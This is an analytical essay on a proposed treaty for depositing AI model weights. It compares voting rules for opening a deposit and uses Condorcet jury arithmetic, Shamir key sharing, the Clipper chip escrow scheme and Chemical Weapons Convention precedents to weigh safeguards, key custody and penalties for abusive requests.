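Supporters of an approval rule can argue that an inspection intrudes on a state's sovereignty and may help a rival to spy, so a state should have to accept one only if a broad group of countries sees a good reason for it. That argument assumes that enough members will vote yes when the reason is good, which supporters of a blocking rule doubt. The short deadline also makes approval harder to get. The accused state has 72 hours to explain itself, so the council may have only a day to study the explanation, and a member that needs longer counts as a no.

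### A majority of fifteen members

The treaty draft published in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a less demanding approval rule. Its Article III creates a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Each member has one vote, a majority approves a challenge inspection, and the permanent members have no veto.

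This rule is appealing because no country can exempt itself. If a superintelligent AI built anywhere would threaten everyone, as the treaty assumes, the most capable states most need inspecting. Permanent seats give those states a say in every decision, which may persuade them to join. But unlike permanent members of the Security Council, they have no veto, and they might well refuse to join a body where eight votes could open their most secret laboratories. All eight votes could come from countries that have no advanced AI and would lose nothing if the decision were wrong.

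The draft is somewhat unclear about how many votes an inspection needs. Its inspection clause requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which seems to mean eight votes. But ten members make a quorum, so six could approve an inspection if a majority of those present were enough. Six members could also block any vote by staying away, because the Council would then lack a quorum. A treaty can prevent both problems by stating the required number of votes, as the CTBT does.

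The choice of inspectors could also give a state a veto. If Anyone Builds It requires both the inspected state and the requesting state to approve each inspector, so a state that lost the vote could reject every name. The draft calls for the agency to keep lists of approved inspectors, which would help if states had to agree to the lists before any dispute began.

### Consensus between the United States and China

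In November 2025 Scher and colleagues at MIRI published the other version of the draft. Its council begins with two members, the United States and China, and may add others. The council can approve a challenge inspection only by consensus, and no clause excludes the state under suspicion from the decision, so either country can veto an inspection of itself or of a friendly state. They say they modelled their challenge inspections on those of the CWC, but a CWC inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects, while a single objection can stop one under this draft.

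They argue that an agreement is viable only if both countries join, and that powerful states will join only if it serves their security and economic interests. If neither country would let others force its sites open, each needs a veto. To compensate, the draft has each country run its own verification effort and requires the technical staff to share everything they learn with both countries.

The veto rule would make challenge inspections least useful against the two states best able to build what the treaty forbids, though it may be the only rule that would get both to sign. A guilty government would use its veto, but an innocent one might well do the same, so a veto would be weak evidence of guilt.

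A veto would not end the dispute either. The draft lets any party with credible evidence of forbidden development take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes. The council reviews these actions but does not have to approve them beforehand. So the United States could lawfully bomb a Chinese data centre without China's agreement, even though it would need that agreement to send an inspector.

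Inspectors from both countries must also approve in writing any training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations before it can start. Disagreement therefore stops the training, whereas disagreement over an inspection stops the inspection. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could refuse to approve Chinese training runs until China relented. This gives both sides a reason to use the inspection veto sparingly, at least while they have declared training runs that could be blocked. Either side could also withhold approval to put pressure on the other in disputes unrelated to AI.

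### When State A or State B sits on the council

Few people would let State A vote on whether to open its own deposit. But excluding it can make approval harder, because the required number of votes may stay the same while the number of voters falls.

Suppose State A and State B each held one of the nine council seats. If blocking an opening took three quarters of all members, it would take seven votes, since three quarters of nine is 6.75. If the treaty barred both states from voting, all seven other members would have to object, and the deposit would be opened if even one abstained. If both states could vote, State A would object and would need only six of those seven members to join it.

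The exclusion looks even-handed but hurts only State A. State B would never have voted to stop its own request, so it loses nothing. Under an approval rule the effect is reversed. A majority of nine is five, and if both states voted, State B would need four of the other seven. If the treaty barred them, it would need five. State A loses nothing this time, because its absence has the same effect as its vote against. The table gives the number of votes needed from the other seven members:

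| Rule | Both states vote | Both barred, share of all nine | Both barred, share of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by a majority | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Blocking by three quarters | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Counting the share among the seven eligible members removes the distortion in both cases. Another solution is to replace the two states with substitutes, so that nine members always vote.

Blocking an inspection under the CWC requires objections from three quarters of all council members, so excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote favours the accuser. If both states were on the council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to object, and nine could allow the inspection by not objecting, instead of 11. Under the CTBT, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour, so the exclusion hurts the accuser, which cannot cast one of them.

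The CTBT is also less clear about which states lose their right to vote. It says that the two states may take part in the deliberations "without voting". The US commentary explains this as a way for states outside the council to present their case, and does not discuss states that are already members. The plain wording covers members too, but a government about to lose a close vote might argue otherwise. The CWC's wording is safer because it bars the two states from voting whether or not they are council members. A deposit treaty could use that wording for the vote and still let both states speak.

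If the two parties are barred from voting, their allies can still vote. A third state might host a data centre where State A's model runs, or its companies might hold shares in the developer. The treaty could bar states with such a direct stake, but if it barred every ally there might be nobody left to vote. Joint requests cause a related problem, because if State C signed State B's request, it would presumably lose its vote too. Under an approval rule, State C would therefore help more by voting for the request without signing it. Under a blocking rule, State B's side would lose nothing if State C signed.

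### Why opening a deposit is different from visiting a site

Inspection treaties set short deadlines because evidence fades. After an underground nuclear explosion, for example, the aftershocks and escaping radioactive xenon are detectable for only a limited time. A sealed deposit does not change, so the first premise of the case for a blocking rule, that evidence fades, mostly does not apply to it. The premise still holds for evidence elsewhere, such as logs in State A's data centres, but the secretariat could seal copies of those logs at once and leave them unread until the council has decided.

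Delay might also be dangerous if State A went on using a forbidden model. Opening the deposit would not stop the model from running, so a power to suspend it would help more. Scher and colleagues include a similar power, which lets technical staff pause a training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. But either superpower could apparently veto the pause, since each can veto any decision the staff make.

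The CTBT's later votes are a safeguard because a council that changes its mind can end an inspection early. Later votes could also stop supervised access that lasts several weeks. But a neutral test might be over in hours, before the council could vote again, and no vote could reverse giving State B a copy of the weights. Both AI drafts let the head of the technical staff tighten some limits immediately in an emergency, with the change lapsing after thirty days unless the council approves it. That is reasonable for a training limit, which can be returned to its old value, but not for an opening, which cannot be undone.

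In a site inspection, the inspected state can also block access in practice by refusing to let inspectors in, as North Korea did in 1993, regardless of the rules. If the depository holds both the file and the key, State A gives up this last means of resistance. The voting rule therefore matters much more than in an inspection treaty, and State A would want a stronger say before the file is opened.

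All this weakens the case for copying the CWC's rule for openings that would reveal a great deal. For those that reveal the least, the rule may suit a deposit better than a physical site, because staff who recompute a hash learn only whether two codes match, while inspectors in a factory see whatever is in front of them.

### A different rule for each degree of opening

If the council is split, its members most likely disagree about the probability of a breach. Suppose their estimates range from 15 to 40 per cent. On the invented values used earlier, a commitment check is worthwhile from 5 per cent and a reading of records from 10 per cent, so every member should accept both. Handing over a copy requires at least 75 per cent, so no member should accept that. It therefore makes sense for a split council to open the deposit for a check or a reading, but not to hand over a copy.

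Scher and colleagues already distinguish between degrees in this way. For models trained within the treaty's limits, their technical staff can require tests without first asking the council. Other parties get access to a model only if its owner grants it. A deposit treaty could extend the idea to all five degrees:

| Degree of opening | Rule | If the council is split |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the commitment | The secretariat decides | It goes ahead |
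| Reading of records | Blocking rule | It goes ahead |
| Neutral test | Approval rule if a state asks, blocking rule if the secretariat asks | It depends on who asked |
| Supervised access | Approval rule | The deposit stays closed |
| Handing over a copy | The owner must consent | The deposit stays closed |

The neutral test is the hardest case. On the earlier figures, leaving a guilty state's model untested is four times as bad as testing an innocent state's model, which favours a blocking rule. But the test exposes decrypted weights to theft, and State A might refuse to join a treaty under which three of nine members could force one at a rival's request. The CTBT's vote on drilling suggests a solution. If the secretariat has read the records, found a discrepancy and itself asked for the test, State B's motives matter less and the default can favour testing.

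Requiring the council's approval for supervised access means that State A's friends could protect it even if it is guilty. This is a real drawback, but a smaller one than if the council decided everything in a single vote, because by this stage the secretariat will have read the records and probably run a test, and its findings will make the friends' position harder to defend.

Requiring the owner's consent before anyone hands over a copy effectively gives State A a veto. That is acceptable here because the other parties can learn most of what they need from a test or supervised access. Scher and colleagues' draft includes an exception that might weaken this protection: the technical body may share "detailed information" with other parties or the public if its head thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. The draft does not specify whether that information could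 include weights, but a deposit treaty would have to specify this.

Separate rules work only if each decision is made separately. Philippe and colleagues designed their escrow so that North Korea could release its declaration in steps, as negotiations advanced. The CTBT also requires inspectors to begin with the least intrusive methods, but once 30 members have approved an inspection, the inspection continues by default. For a deposit, permission to read records should expire when the staff have read them, and a test should require a new decision. Otherwise State B could win an easy vote on the records and use that approval to get access to the weights.

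State B will also have a reason to understate how much it is asking for. It might use the term "neutral test" for a session in which its engineers question the model freely. The secretariat could classify each request by what people would learn from it, but members may dispute the classification. The CTBT has a rule for a similar problem. Its council decides procedural matters by a simple majority and matters of substance by two thirds, and if members disagree about which kind a question is, the council treats it as a matter of substance unless two thirds decide otherwise. A deposit treaty could likewise apply the stricter rule whenever members cannot agree on the degree of opening.

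## Choosing the majority and dividing the keys

The treaty must specify how many of the nine members have to agree before anyone tests State A's model, whether five, six, or all nine. Requiring fewer votes would let inspectors examine more breaches, but they would also open more deposits of states that have complied. The drafters also have to decide who holds the decryption key, because the keyholders could block an approved opening by refusing to use it.

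### How often nine members get it right

Suppose each of the nine members judges the evidence independently and is right 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), whether State A is guilty or innocent. The chance that exactly six are right is 84 × 0.8^6 × 0.2^3, or 17.6 per cent, since there are 84 ways to choose six members out of nine. After a real breach, a council that needs six votes would open the deposit 91.4 per cent of the time, which is the total after adding the chances for seven, eight and nine. If State A is innocent, the deposit opens only when at least six members are wrong, which happens 0.3 per cent of the time.

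| Rule | Opens after a real breach | Opens when State A is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by five | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Approval by six | 91.4% | 0.3% |
| Approval by seven | 73.8% | 0.03% |
| Approval by all nine | 13.4% | 0.00005% |
| Blocking by seven | 99.97% | 26.2% |

Unanimity almost never opens an innocent state's deposit, but it leaves about 87 per cent of breaches unexamined. The blocking rule misses almost no breaches but opens about a quarter of innocent deposits. Its figures are the same as for approval by three because any three members can let an opening through.

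With five votes needed, the council is right 98 per cent of the time, even though each member is right only 80 per cent. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the general result in 1785. He assumed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, that voters judge independently and that each has the same chance of being right, above 50 per cent. Under those assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows.

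Both assumptions matter. If State A hid its breach so well that each member had only a 40 per cent chance of spotting it, a majority of the nine would spot it 27 per cent of the time, and adding members would lower that figure further.

### When three members always take a side

Suppose three council members are allies of State A and always vote in its favour, whatever the evidence, while the other six judge as before. After a real breach, approval by six then requires all six of the others to be right, and the chance of that is 0.8^6, or 26.2 per cent. In the next table, the first figure in each pair is the chance of opening after a real breach, and the second is the chance of opening when State A is innocent.

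| Rule | No bloc | Three always side with A | Three always side with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by five | 98.0% / 2.0% | 65.5% / 0.2% | 99.8% / 34.5% |
| Approval by six | 91.4% / 0.3% | 26.2% / 0.006% | 98.3% / 9.9% |
| Blocking by seven | 99.97% / 26.2% | 98.3% / 9.9% | 100% / 100% |

The blocking rule works very well when State A has friends among the members, but it fails when State B does. If three members never object to a request from State B, only six could ever object, and the rule needs seven. State B could then open any deposit. The same happens if each state has three friends. In that case, requiring approval by six members catches 51 per cent of breaches and wrongly opens 0.8 per cent of innocent deposits, while requiring approval by five catches 90 per cent and wrongly opens 10 per cent.

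To choose between the rules, the drafters have to weigh missed breaches against wrongful openings. When the suspicion before the vote is exactly at the evidence threshold for an opening, the expected harm from each is equal, so the two error rates can be added. The total is lowest for a simple majority of five, with or without a bloc. Without a bloc, it is about 4 percentage points for approval by five, 9 for approval by six and 26 for the blocking rule. With whichever bloc does the most damage, the totals are 35, 74 and 100.

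Requiring six votes works better against the worst bloc when a wrongful opening weighs more than about twice as much as a missed breach. With the invented harm values used earlier and a starting suspicion of 20 per cent, the two mistakes weigh the same for a neutral test, but a wrongful opening weighs two and a half times as much for supervised access. This suggests requiring five votes for a neutral test and six for supervised access. I have limited confidence in the exact numbers, but it is hard to find assumptions under which unanimity looks sensible.

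The choice of members can matter as much as the number of votes. If State A had two loyal friends on the council instead of three, requiring approval from six members would catch 58 per cent of breaches instead of 26.

### When every member has read the same intelligence

The analysis so far assumes that the members make mistakes independently. In practice, all nine would probably read the same secretariat report, based on the same intelligence from State B, so a misleading report would mislead all of them.

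Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, worked out how this affects Condorcet's theorem. In their model, votes depend on the truth only through the shared evidence. Adding voters can correct individual misreadings of that evidence, but not evidence that is itself misleading. As the group grows, the chance of a correct majority therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, rather than certainty.

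Suppose the intelligence is misleading in one case in ten, and each member interprets it correctly 87.5 per cent of the time. Each member is still right 80 per cent of the time overall, because 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8. But the council does much worse:

| Rule | Breach, separate evidence | Breach, shared evidence | Innocent, separate evidence | Innocent, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
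| Approval by five | 98.0% | 89.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Approval by six | 91.4% | 88.4% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Approval by all nine | 13.4% | 27.1% | 0.00005% | 3.0% |

Raising the majority from five to six now gives an innocent State A almost no extra protection. Even a unanimous vote is much weaker evidence than it seems. If nine members judged separately, their agreement would multiply the odds of a breach by 4^9, or about 262,000. If they share one source that misleads a tenth of the time, their agreement can multiply the odds by at most nine, as much as one positive neutral test in the earlier example. Dietrich and List draw the same conclusion for criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury, however large, may be unable to establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

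A respected colleague can have a similar effect, even when no member is biased. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model in which voters sometimes copy an "opinion leader". If two of the nine members always copy a third, who is honest and as competent as the rest, a six-vote requirement catches 84 per cent of breaches instead of 91 per cent. It also wrongly opens 2 per cent of innocent deposits instead of 0.3 per cent.

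The main remedy for shared intelligence is the independent corroboration described earlier. Members could also write down their judgements before they meet. They should still discuss the case, since one member may know something the others don't, but the written judgements would show how much of the final agreement came from the discussion.

Some critics, including Muirhead according to the encyclopedia, object to jury theorems more fundamentally because they doubt that political decisions have correct answers. There is a correct answer to whether State A trained a model above the limit, but there may not be one to whether finding out is worth the risk to State A's secrets. The council could vote on the two questions separately, so that a member who thinks opening the material is too dangerous doesn't have to pretend the evidence is weak.

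### Dividing a key into nine shares

If one official held the whole decryption key, the voting rule would depend on that official's honesty. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) shows how to divide a key into n shares so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 reveal nothing about it. The paper starts from a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary locks, the cabinet would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. For a council of nine that also requires six members, the numbers would be 126 locks and 56 keys per member.

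Shamir's method gives each holder a point on a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The curve can then be a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and the holders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the 7. A single holder can't, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere.

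For six holders out of nine, the line becomes a curve with five random coefficients:

q(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here K is the key, and the nine holders each receive one of the values q(1) to q(9). Any six of these points determine the curve, and therefore the key, K = q(0). With only five points, one curve fits for every possible key. All those keys are equally likely because the calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime number.

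Each share is about as long as the key, so a holder has to guard only about 256 bits. The weights can also be divided. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses splitting every parameter of a model into shares, which several parties could use to run the model jointly without any of them seeing it. This would be useful for neutral tests, but the paper lists it as an open problem, and each party would have to store about two terabytes for a two-terabyte model.

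If the key is divided into nine shares and any six can recover it, any four holders can keep the deposit closed by doing nothing, because only five shares are left. Shamir considered this an advantage in a group of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests". It lets a large enough majority act and a large enough minority block action, without giving every member a veto, which could paralyse the group.

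But any six holders can also open the deposit without a lawful vote by meeting in secret and combining their shares to recover the key. The cryptography would not show whether the council had approved. The depository can make this harder by keeping the encrypted file and refusing to load it without a signed record of the vote. Six dishonest holders would then also need dishonest staff at the depository, unless a spy had already copied the file.

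The holders should also never see the recovered key. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally, three executives insert their cards into a machine, which assembles the key, signs the cheque and destroys the key. A sealed computer at the depository could open the escrowed material in the same way.

### Where the vote and the keys disagree

Key shares suit an approval rule because the deposit stays closed until enough people act. Under a blocking rule, the deposit should open when people don't act, but someone still has to release any share kept in a safe.

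Suppose State B asks for State A's training records, which must be opened unless seven members object. Three object and six don't, so the law requires the records to be opened. If the members also hold the key shares, all six who didn't object must hand theirs over. If one of them is afraid of State A and does nothing, the records stay closed. In practice, opening the records now requires the approval of six members, even though the rule only requires that fewer than seven object. With three members loyal to State A, the chance of opening after a real breach falls from 98.3 per cent to 26.2 per cent, assuming that everyone who votes to block also withholds a share.

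Lowering the number of shares needed from six to three would match the arithmetic of the blocking rule, but silence would still count as refusal, and any three holders could open the deposit in secret. A blocking rule needs either holders who are obliged to release their shares once the secretariat certifies the result, or a key that the secretariat holds itself.

| Legal rule | Custody that fits it | Main weakness |
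|---|---|---|
| Approval by six | Nine shares, of which six recover the key | Six holders can open the deposit without a vote |
| Blocking by seven | Holders bound to release their shares | Four holders can break the rule and keep the deposit closed |
| Blocking by seven | A key held by the secretariat | The staff can open the deposit without a vote |
| Owner's consent | A share that only the owner holds | The owner can refuse even if it is guilty |

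The secretariat could therefore hold a separate key to the training records, while nine people hold shares of the key to the weights. If secretariat staff misused their key, they would expose State A's records but not its model.

A computer could also count the votes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes security hardware for AI chips that would enforce rules agreed between states. The hardware would accept new rules only with digital signatures from certain key states or a large majority of all participants, so each signature would serve as a vote. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor accepts an update once it has counted a set number of valid signatures from different signers, and that number can differ between types of update.

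That flexibility would be useful for a deposit, because the same key decrypts the weights for a neutral test and for supervised access. If any five holders can combine their shares to recover the key, they can do so for either purpose, even if the treaty requires six votes for supervised access. A sealed computer that holds the key and checks signatures could require five for a test and six for supervised access. But the parties would have to trust the computer, and Shamir's cheque-signing machine was safer in that it stored no secret.

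A computer could even apply a blocking rule by opening the records unless seven signed objections arrived before a deadline. But it couldn't distinguish an objection that nobody sent from one that somebody intercepted, so State B could get the records opened by cutting a cable. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* similarly notes that anyone can prove an update was signed by showing the signature, but that proving it was not signed would probably take evidence from every device that holds the signing key. The secretariat would at least have to contact each member and confirm its position.

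A hardware update could also change who approves later updates and how many signatures they need. Drafters of a deposit treaty should be wary of copying this, because if five members could change the rules, they could let themselves open anything.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that such signatures could give states a lasting say over how AI is used. It acknowledges that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by making chips without the hardware. State A could similarly leave its old models under the council's control but never deposit the next one.

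### Lost shares and new holders

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to cancel the result of its election because of a lost key. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* relays the association's explanation that three trustees each held part of the key to the encrypted votes, and that all three parts were needed so that no two trustees could collude. One trustee irretrievably lost his part. The association decided to run the election again with a system in which any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. Turner, a journalist, reported that the association also replaced the trustee who lost his part, who had resigned, and promised clearer written procedures.

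The association could hold another election, but the council might never get another chance to examine a particular model. Suppose each holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing its share before the council needs it. If all nine shares are necessary, the chance that the deposit can't be opened is 37 per cent. If six are enough, it is about 0.06 per cent, because at least four holders would have to lose theirs.

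Lost shares also make an opening easier to block long before they make it impossible. Once two of the nine shares are lost, six of the remaining seven holders must cooperate, so two holders can block an opening, where it previously took four. If three holders are friendly to State A, the loss of one other holder's share gives them a veto. The secretariat should therefore check regularly that every holder can still use its share, perhaps by having them decrypt a harmless test file protected in the same way.

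Key holders need practice too. Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) observe that trustees in electronic elections rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. A diplomat who inherits a key share in a sealed envelope from her predecessor may likewise not know what it is for.

When council seats change hands, new members need shares and departing members must lose theirs. Shamir's method allows this without changing the key or re-encrypting the deposit. The holders move to a new random curve that crosses the axis at the same point K, and each current member gets a new share. Old shares can't be combined with new ones. Shoup (2025) describes a simple way to issue and reissue verifiable shares. He considers it suitable for committees of up to about 13 that do this only occasionally, which would include a council of nine that rotates once a year.

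Six old shares can still recover the key, so former holders must destroy theirs. Nobody can prove that a state kept no copy, but as long as four of the nine former holders erase their shares, the other five can't recover the key. If even four erasures can't be relied on, the depository has to re-encrypt the model with a new key and destroy the old encrypted file.

### Pressure on the holders, and a share for State A

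Under this arrangement, State A must frighten or bribe four holders to keep its deposit closed, while State B would have to do the same to six to open it unlawfully. A holder might be an official with family in one of the two countries, or a small state that depends on State A for loans. If the holders are also council members, a threat against one official can influence both how that official votes and whether they use their key.

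The treaty can separate voting from holding the key shares. Council members would vote, and nine institutions in different countries, such as courts or central banks, would hold the shares and have no say in the decision. These institutions would be legally bound to release their shares on a certified vote and forbidden to release them otherwise. A holder under pressure could then truthfully say that it has no choice, though coercion would still be possible.

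Regular reissuing also helps against theft. A spy who steals one share a year can recover the key after six years if the shares never change. If the holders replace the shares every year, the six stolen shares come from six different curves and cannot be combined to recover the key.

For stronger protection, State A may ask for a share without which nobody can recover the key. This is technically easy. The depository combines a secret string from State A with a second string to make the key, and divides only the second string among the nine holders. Even if all nine were corrupt, they couldn't open the deposit without State A.

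State A could also keep the deposit closed after a real breach, which would defeat much of its purpose. Handing over a copy should require the owner's consent anyway, but the same key decrypts the weights for copying and for testing, so a share of this kind would let State A veto tests too.

Weighted shares are a possible compromise. Shamir suggested giving a company's president three shares, each vice-president two and other executives one. A treaty could give State A two shares out of eleven and require seven to open the material. Five of the other nine holders would then be enough with State A's consent, and seven without it. But a guilty State A would withhold its consent, so opening the material after a breach would in effect require seven votes. That rule catches 73.8 per cent of breaches when everyone judges honestly, and none when three of the nine side with State A.

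State A has a stronger claim to attend an opening than to hold a share of the key. Its officials could watch the holders combine their shares, check that the computer runs only the agreed test, and see it erase the key afterwards. This would let them detect an abuse but not prevent a lawful opening.

### The Clipper chip

The United States tried split custody in the 1990s. In April 1993 the government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let officials decrypt them for a lawful wiretap. Every chip had its own 80-bit key, which the government divided into two parts, neither of which revealed anything about the key on its own. The Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) named the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury as the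 agencies that would hold the parts.

Smid, who managed the programme, and Denning, one of its outside reviewers, describe the precautions in *Key Escrowing Today*. Officers from both agencies had to be present when the chips received their keys, and if one of them left the room, everybody had to leave and lock it. Each agency kept four copies of its key parts, in two sets of safes that took two people to open. To release a key, two officers from each agency carried disks to the place where investigators were listening, and checked the serial number of the decryption machine before loading them. The investigators had to erase the key when the wiretap ended. If the agencies received no confirmation, they were to alert the Justice Department.

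These are good models for a depository, particularly the confirmation that a key no longer exists. The scheme also shows how key holders work when they are bound to release. Investigators had to certify that they had legal authority for the wiretap, and a government lawyer had to confirm it. On receiving the certification, the agencies "shall release" their parts. Because the agencies had no vote, they could catch a defective request but could not stop a properly certified one, even if the decision behind it was bad.

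The two agencies had little independence from each other because both answered to the president. NIST also managed the whole programme. The Justice Department wrote the release procedures and audited compliance with them, although the FBI, the first intended user, was part of that department. NIST's *Responses to Questions from the Senate Subcommittee on Technology and the Law* (1994) said officials were considering organisations outside the cabinet departments as alternatives. Nine key shares would offer just as little protection if six of the holders took orders from State B.

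Clipper never really tested its agencies, which had not released any operational keys by mid-1994. The Federal Register (1994) recorded that nearly all comments from industry and individuals opposed the standard, for reasons including privacy, the secret encryption method and the lack of procedures for holding keys. According to Crypto Museum, the chip went into only one product, a telephone encryption device from AT&T, and was defunct by 1996. So there is no evidence that split custody failed, or that it would have withstood a determined president. Clipper did fail to persuade people to entrust their keys to this arrangement, and using the chip was voluntary, as joining a treaty would be.

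The chip also had technical loopholes. Each call carried a data field that investigators needed for decryption, and the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to forge a field that the receiving chip would accept but the government could not use. The check on the field was only 16 bits long, so a forger needed about 65,000 attempts, or roughly 42 minutes. Denning and Smid considered the forgery impractical for live telephone calls but possible for email sent with a related chip.

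Users could also encrypt a message themselves before the chip encrypted it again. NIST told the Senate that nobody could detect this without first removing the chip's encryption. State A could do the same to its deposit by encrypting the weights with its own secret key, encrypting the result with the council's key, and publishing a hash of each encrypted file. Both hashes would match, but after six holders released their shares, the staff would find another encrypted file. To rule this out, the secretariat should decrypt the deposit and run the model once in a sealed room on the day it arrives, while State A still has every reason to cooperate.

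## Deterring frivolous and politically motivated requests

Voting rules and divided keys affect which requests succeed, but they do not stop State B from making one. State B may have real evidence against State A, or it may want to see how State A builds its models or to create a headline about suspected cheating in the week before a summit. Without a penalty for baseless requests, the council could spend much of its time on them, but if the penalties are too harsh, states will keep real suspicions to themselves.

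### Honest, careless and abusive requests

A request that uncovers no breach may have been honest. State B may have gathered good evidence, checked it and still drawn the wrong conclusion. For example, a government could have believed in good faith that Iraq's aluminium tubes were for centrifuges. A careless request is one that State B believes but has not checked, such as an accusation based on the forged Niger documents.

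Other requests are abusive because State B has no real suspicion and may simply want secrets. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a British practice inspection in which the accusing side's observer arrived with a list of intelligence to collect. The hosts kept him in a small room throughout, so he called a press conference and angrily accused them of hiding essential information.

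A state might also file a request in order to embarrass the inspected state, as the press conference suggests, or to delay its work. For example, State B might file one just before State A releases a new model, so that State A's best engineers spend the month answering questions.

State B's request can help distinguish a real suspicion from a pretext. If the dispute is about how much computation went into training, the records may well settle it. The secretariat can offer to read them, and a state that only wants the answer has little reason to refuse. If State B insists on seeing the training code instead, it probably wants the code itself. This test is not conclusive, since State B may honestly believe that State A falsified the records. It also cannot catch a state that only wants publicity, because that state will accept any opening it is offered.

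### When a hostile accuser is right

The United States, Britain and France had obvious political reasons to accuse Syria under Bashar al-Assad. The United States supported rebels against him, and all three countries bombed Syrian sites in April 2018. Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) in 2013, then declared and gave up a stockpile of 1,308 tonnes. But according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, international investigators later found that Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

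More evidence emerged after Assad fell. The OPCW, which carries out the convention, reported that experts from his chemical weapons programme disclosed a location with undeclared items in August 2025, some of which may have counted as chemical weapons (OPCW, 2026). The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* welcomed the destruction in August 2026 of 42 munitions left over from the programme. Assad's enemies were right about his weapons, even though they also wanted to weaken him. The United States and Britain had been just as hostile to Saddam Hussein fifteen years before the airstrikes, but their claims about his weapons were wrong.

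Russia and Ukraine accuse each other of using toxic chemicals in their war. In TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*, Russia's envoy to the OPCW called the Western accusations against his country a campaign to distract attention. FDD's *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, a page from an American advocacy group, likewise describes Russia's accusations against Ukraine as a distraction, and says all the earlier ones proved groundless. Both sides have a motive to accuse the other, so motive cannot show who is telling the truth, but evidence might. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain, an ally of Ukraine, says the OPCW's staff have confirmed that the methods behind Ukraine's national report on Russian chemical use meet their standards.

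A treaty should not reject a request merely because it is politically motivated. Both the CWC and the CTBT have rules against frivolous or abusive requests, but neither makes political motive a separate ground. When State B asks to open a deposit, the council should consider what State B knew when it filed the request and whether it left out facts that weakened its case.

### What an abuser stands to gain

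A state with no real suspicion gains from making a request when

aG > fP.

Here a is the chance that the council approves the opening, and G is what the opening would be worth to the requesting state. The chance that the council finds the request abusive is f, and P is the penalty. Suppose State B has a 10 per cent chance of an opening worth 50 to it, in the arbitrary units used earlier, and faces a 50 per cent chance of a finding of abuse. Before any penalty, it gains 5 on average from asking, so the penalty has to exceed 10 to deter it.

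The chance of a finding against State B may be lower than 50 per cent, because State B will not put in writing that it invented the suspicion, and its allies on the council will vote against any finding. If the chance is only 20 per cent, the penalty has to exceed 25.

It is easier to reduce what State B can gain. If the secretariat tells it only whether State A's model is above or below the limit, the opening might be worth 5 instead of 50:

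| What State B learns | Value to State B | Penalty needed if f is 50% | Penalty needed if f is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| How State A built the model | 50 | More than 10 | More than 25 |
| One yes-or-no answer | 5 | More than 1 | More than 2.5 |

An honest State B loses little under this restriction, because it usually wanted only the yes-or-no answer. But several narrow answers can together reveal more than each does alone, as repeated audit scores can. War on the Rocks, a national security magazine, warns that a rival could also combine them with satellite images and data on hiring and electricity use. Before running another test, the secretariat should consider what State B could work out from all the answers so far.

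Narrow answers also don't reduce the publicity State B can get just by filing a request. If the headlines are worth 3 to State B, a request for a yes-or-no answer is worth 3.5 in total, and the penalty has to exceed 7 even when the chance of a finding is 50 per cent. The treaty could keep requests confidential until the council decides, but the 28 experts at Tucker's workshop thought that anything the CWC's council discussed was likely to leak. It might help more if the secretariat announced a negative result as soon as it had one.

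### Penalties that spare honest accusers

The simplest rule would penalise every request that fails to uncover a breach. Nobody would have to investigate State B's motives, but the rule would also deter honest states. In the earlier example of a neutral test, a suspicion of 20 per cent was just enough to justify the test. Of 100 such tests, 74 came back negative. With a penalty of 10, State B would therefore lose 7.4 on average by making a request that the council should approve.

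State B's gain from an honest request is much smaller. The test detects a breach in 18 of the 100 cases, so if each detection is worth 40 to all the parties together, the average benefit is 7.2. State B receives only part of that benefit but bears the whole penalty. If its share is a tenth, it gains 0.72 on average, and even a penalty of 1 would deter it from making the request.

The penalty should therefore depend on what State B knew, which the council will sometimes misjudge. Suppose the council wrongly finds abuse in 5 per cent of honest requests. An honest State B would still make the request if the penalty was below 14.4, since 5 per cent of 14.4 is 0.72. If the council detects half of all abuse, a penalty above 10 would deter a state that wants State A's methods, so a penalty of 12 would work. If the council detects only a fifth, the penalty has to exceed 25, and no penalty can deter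 abuse without also deterring honest requests.

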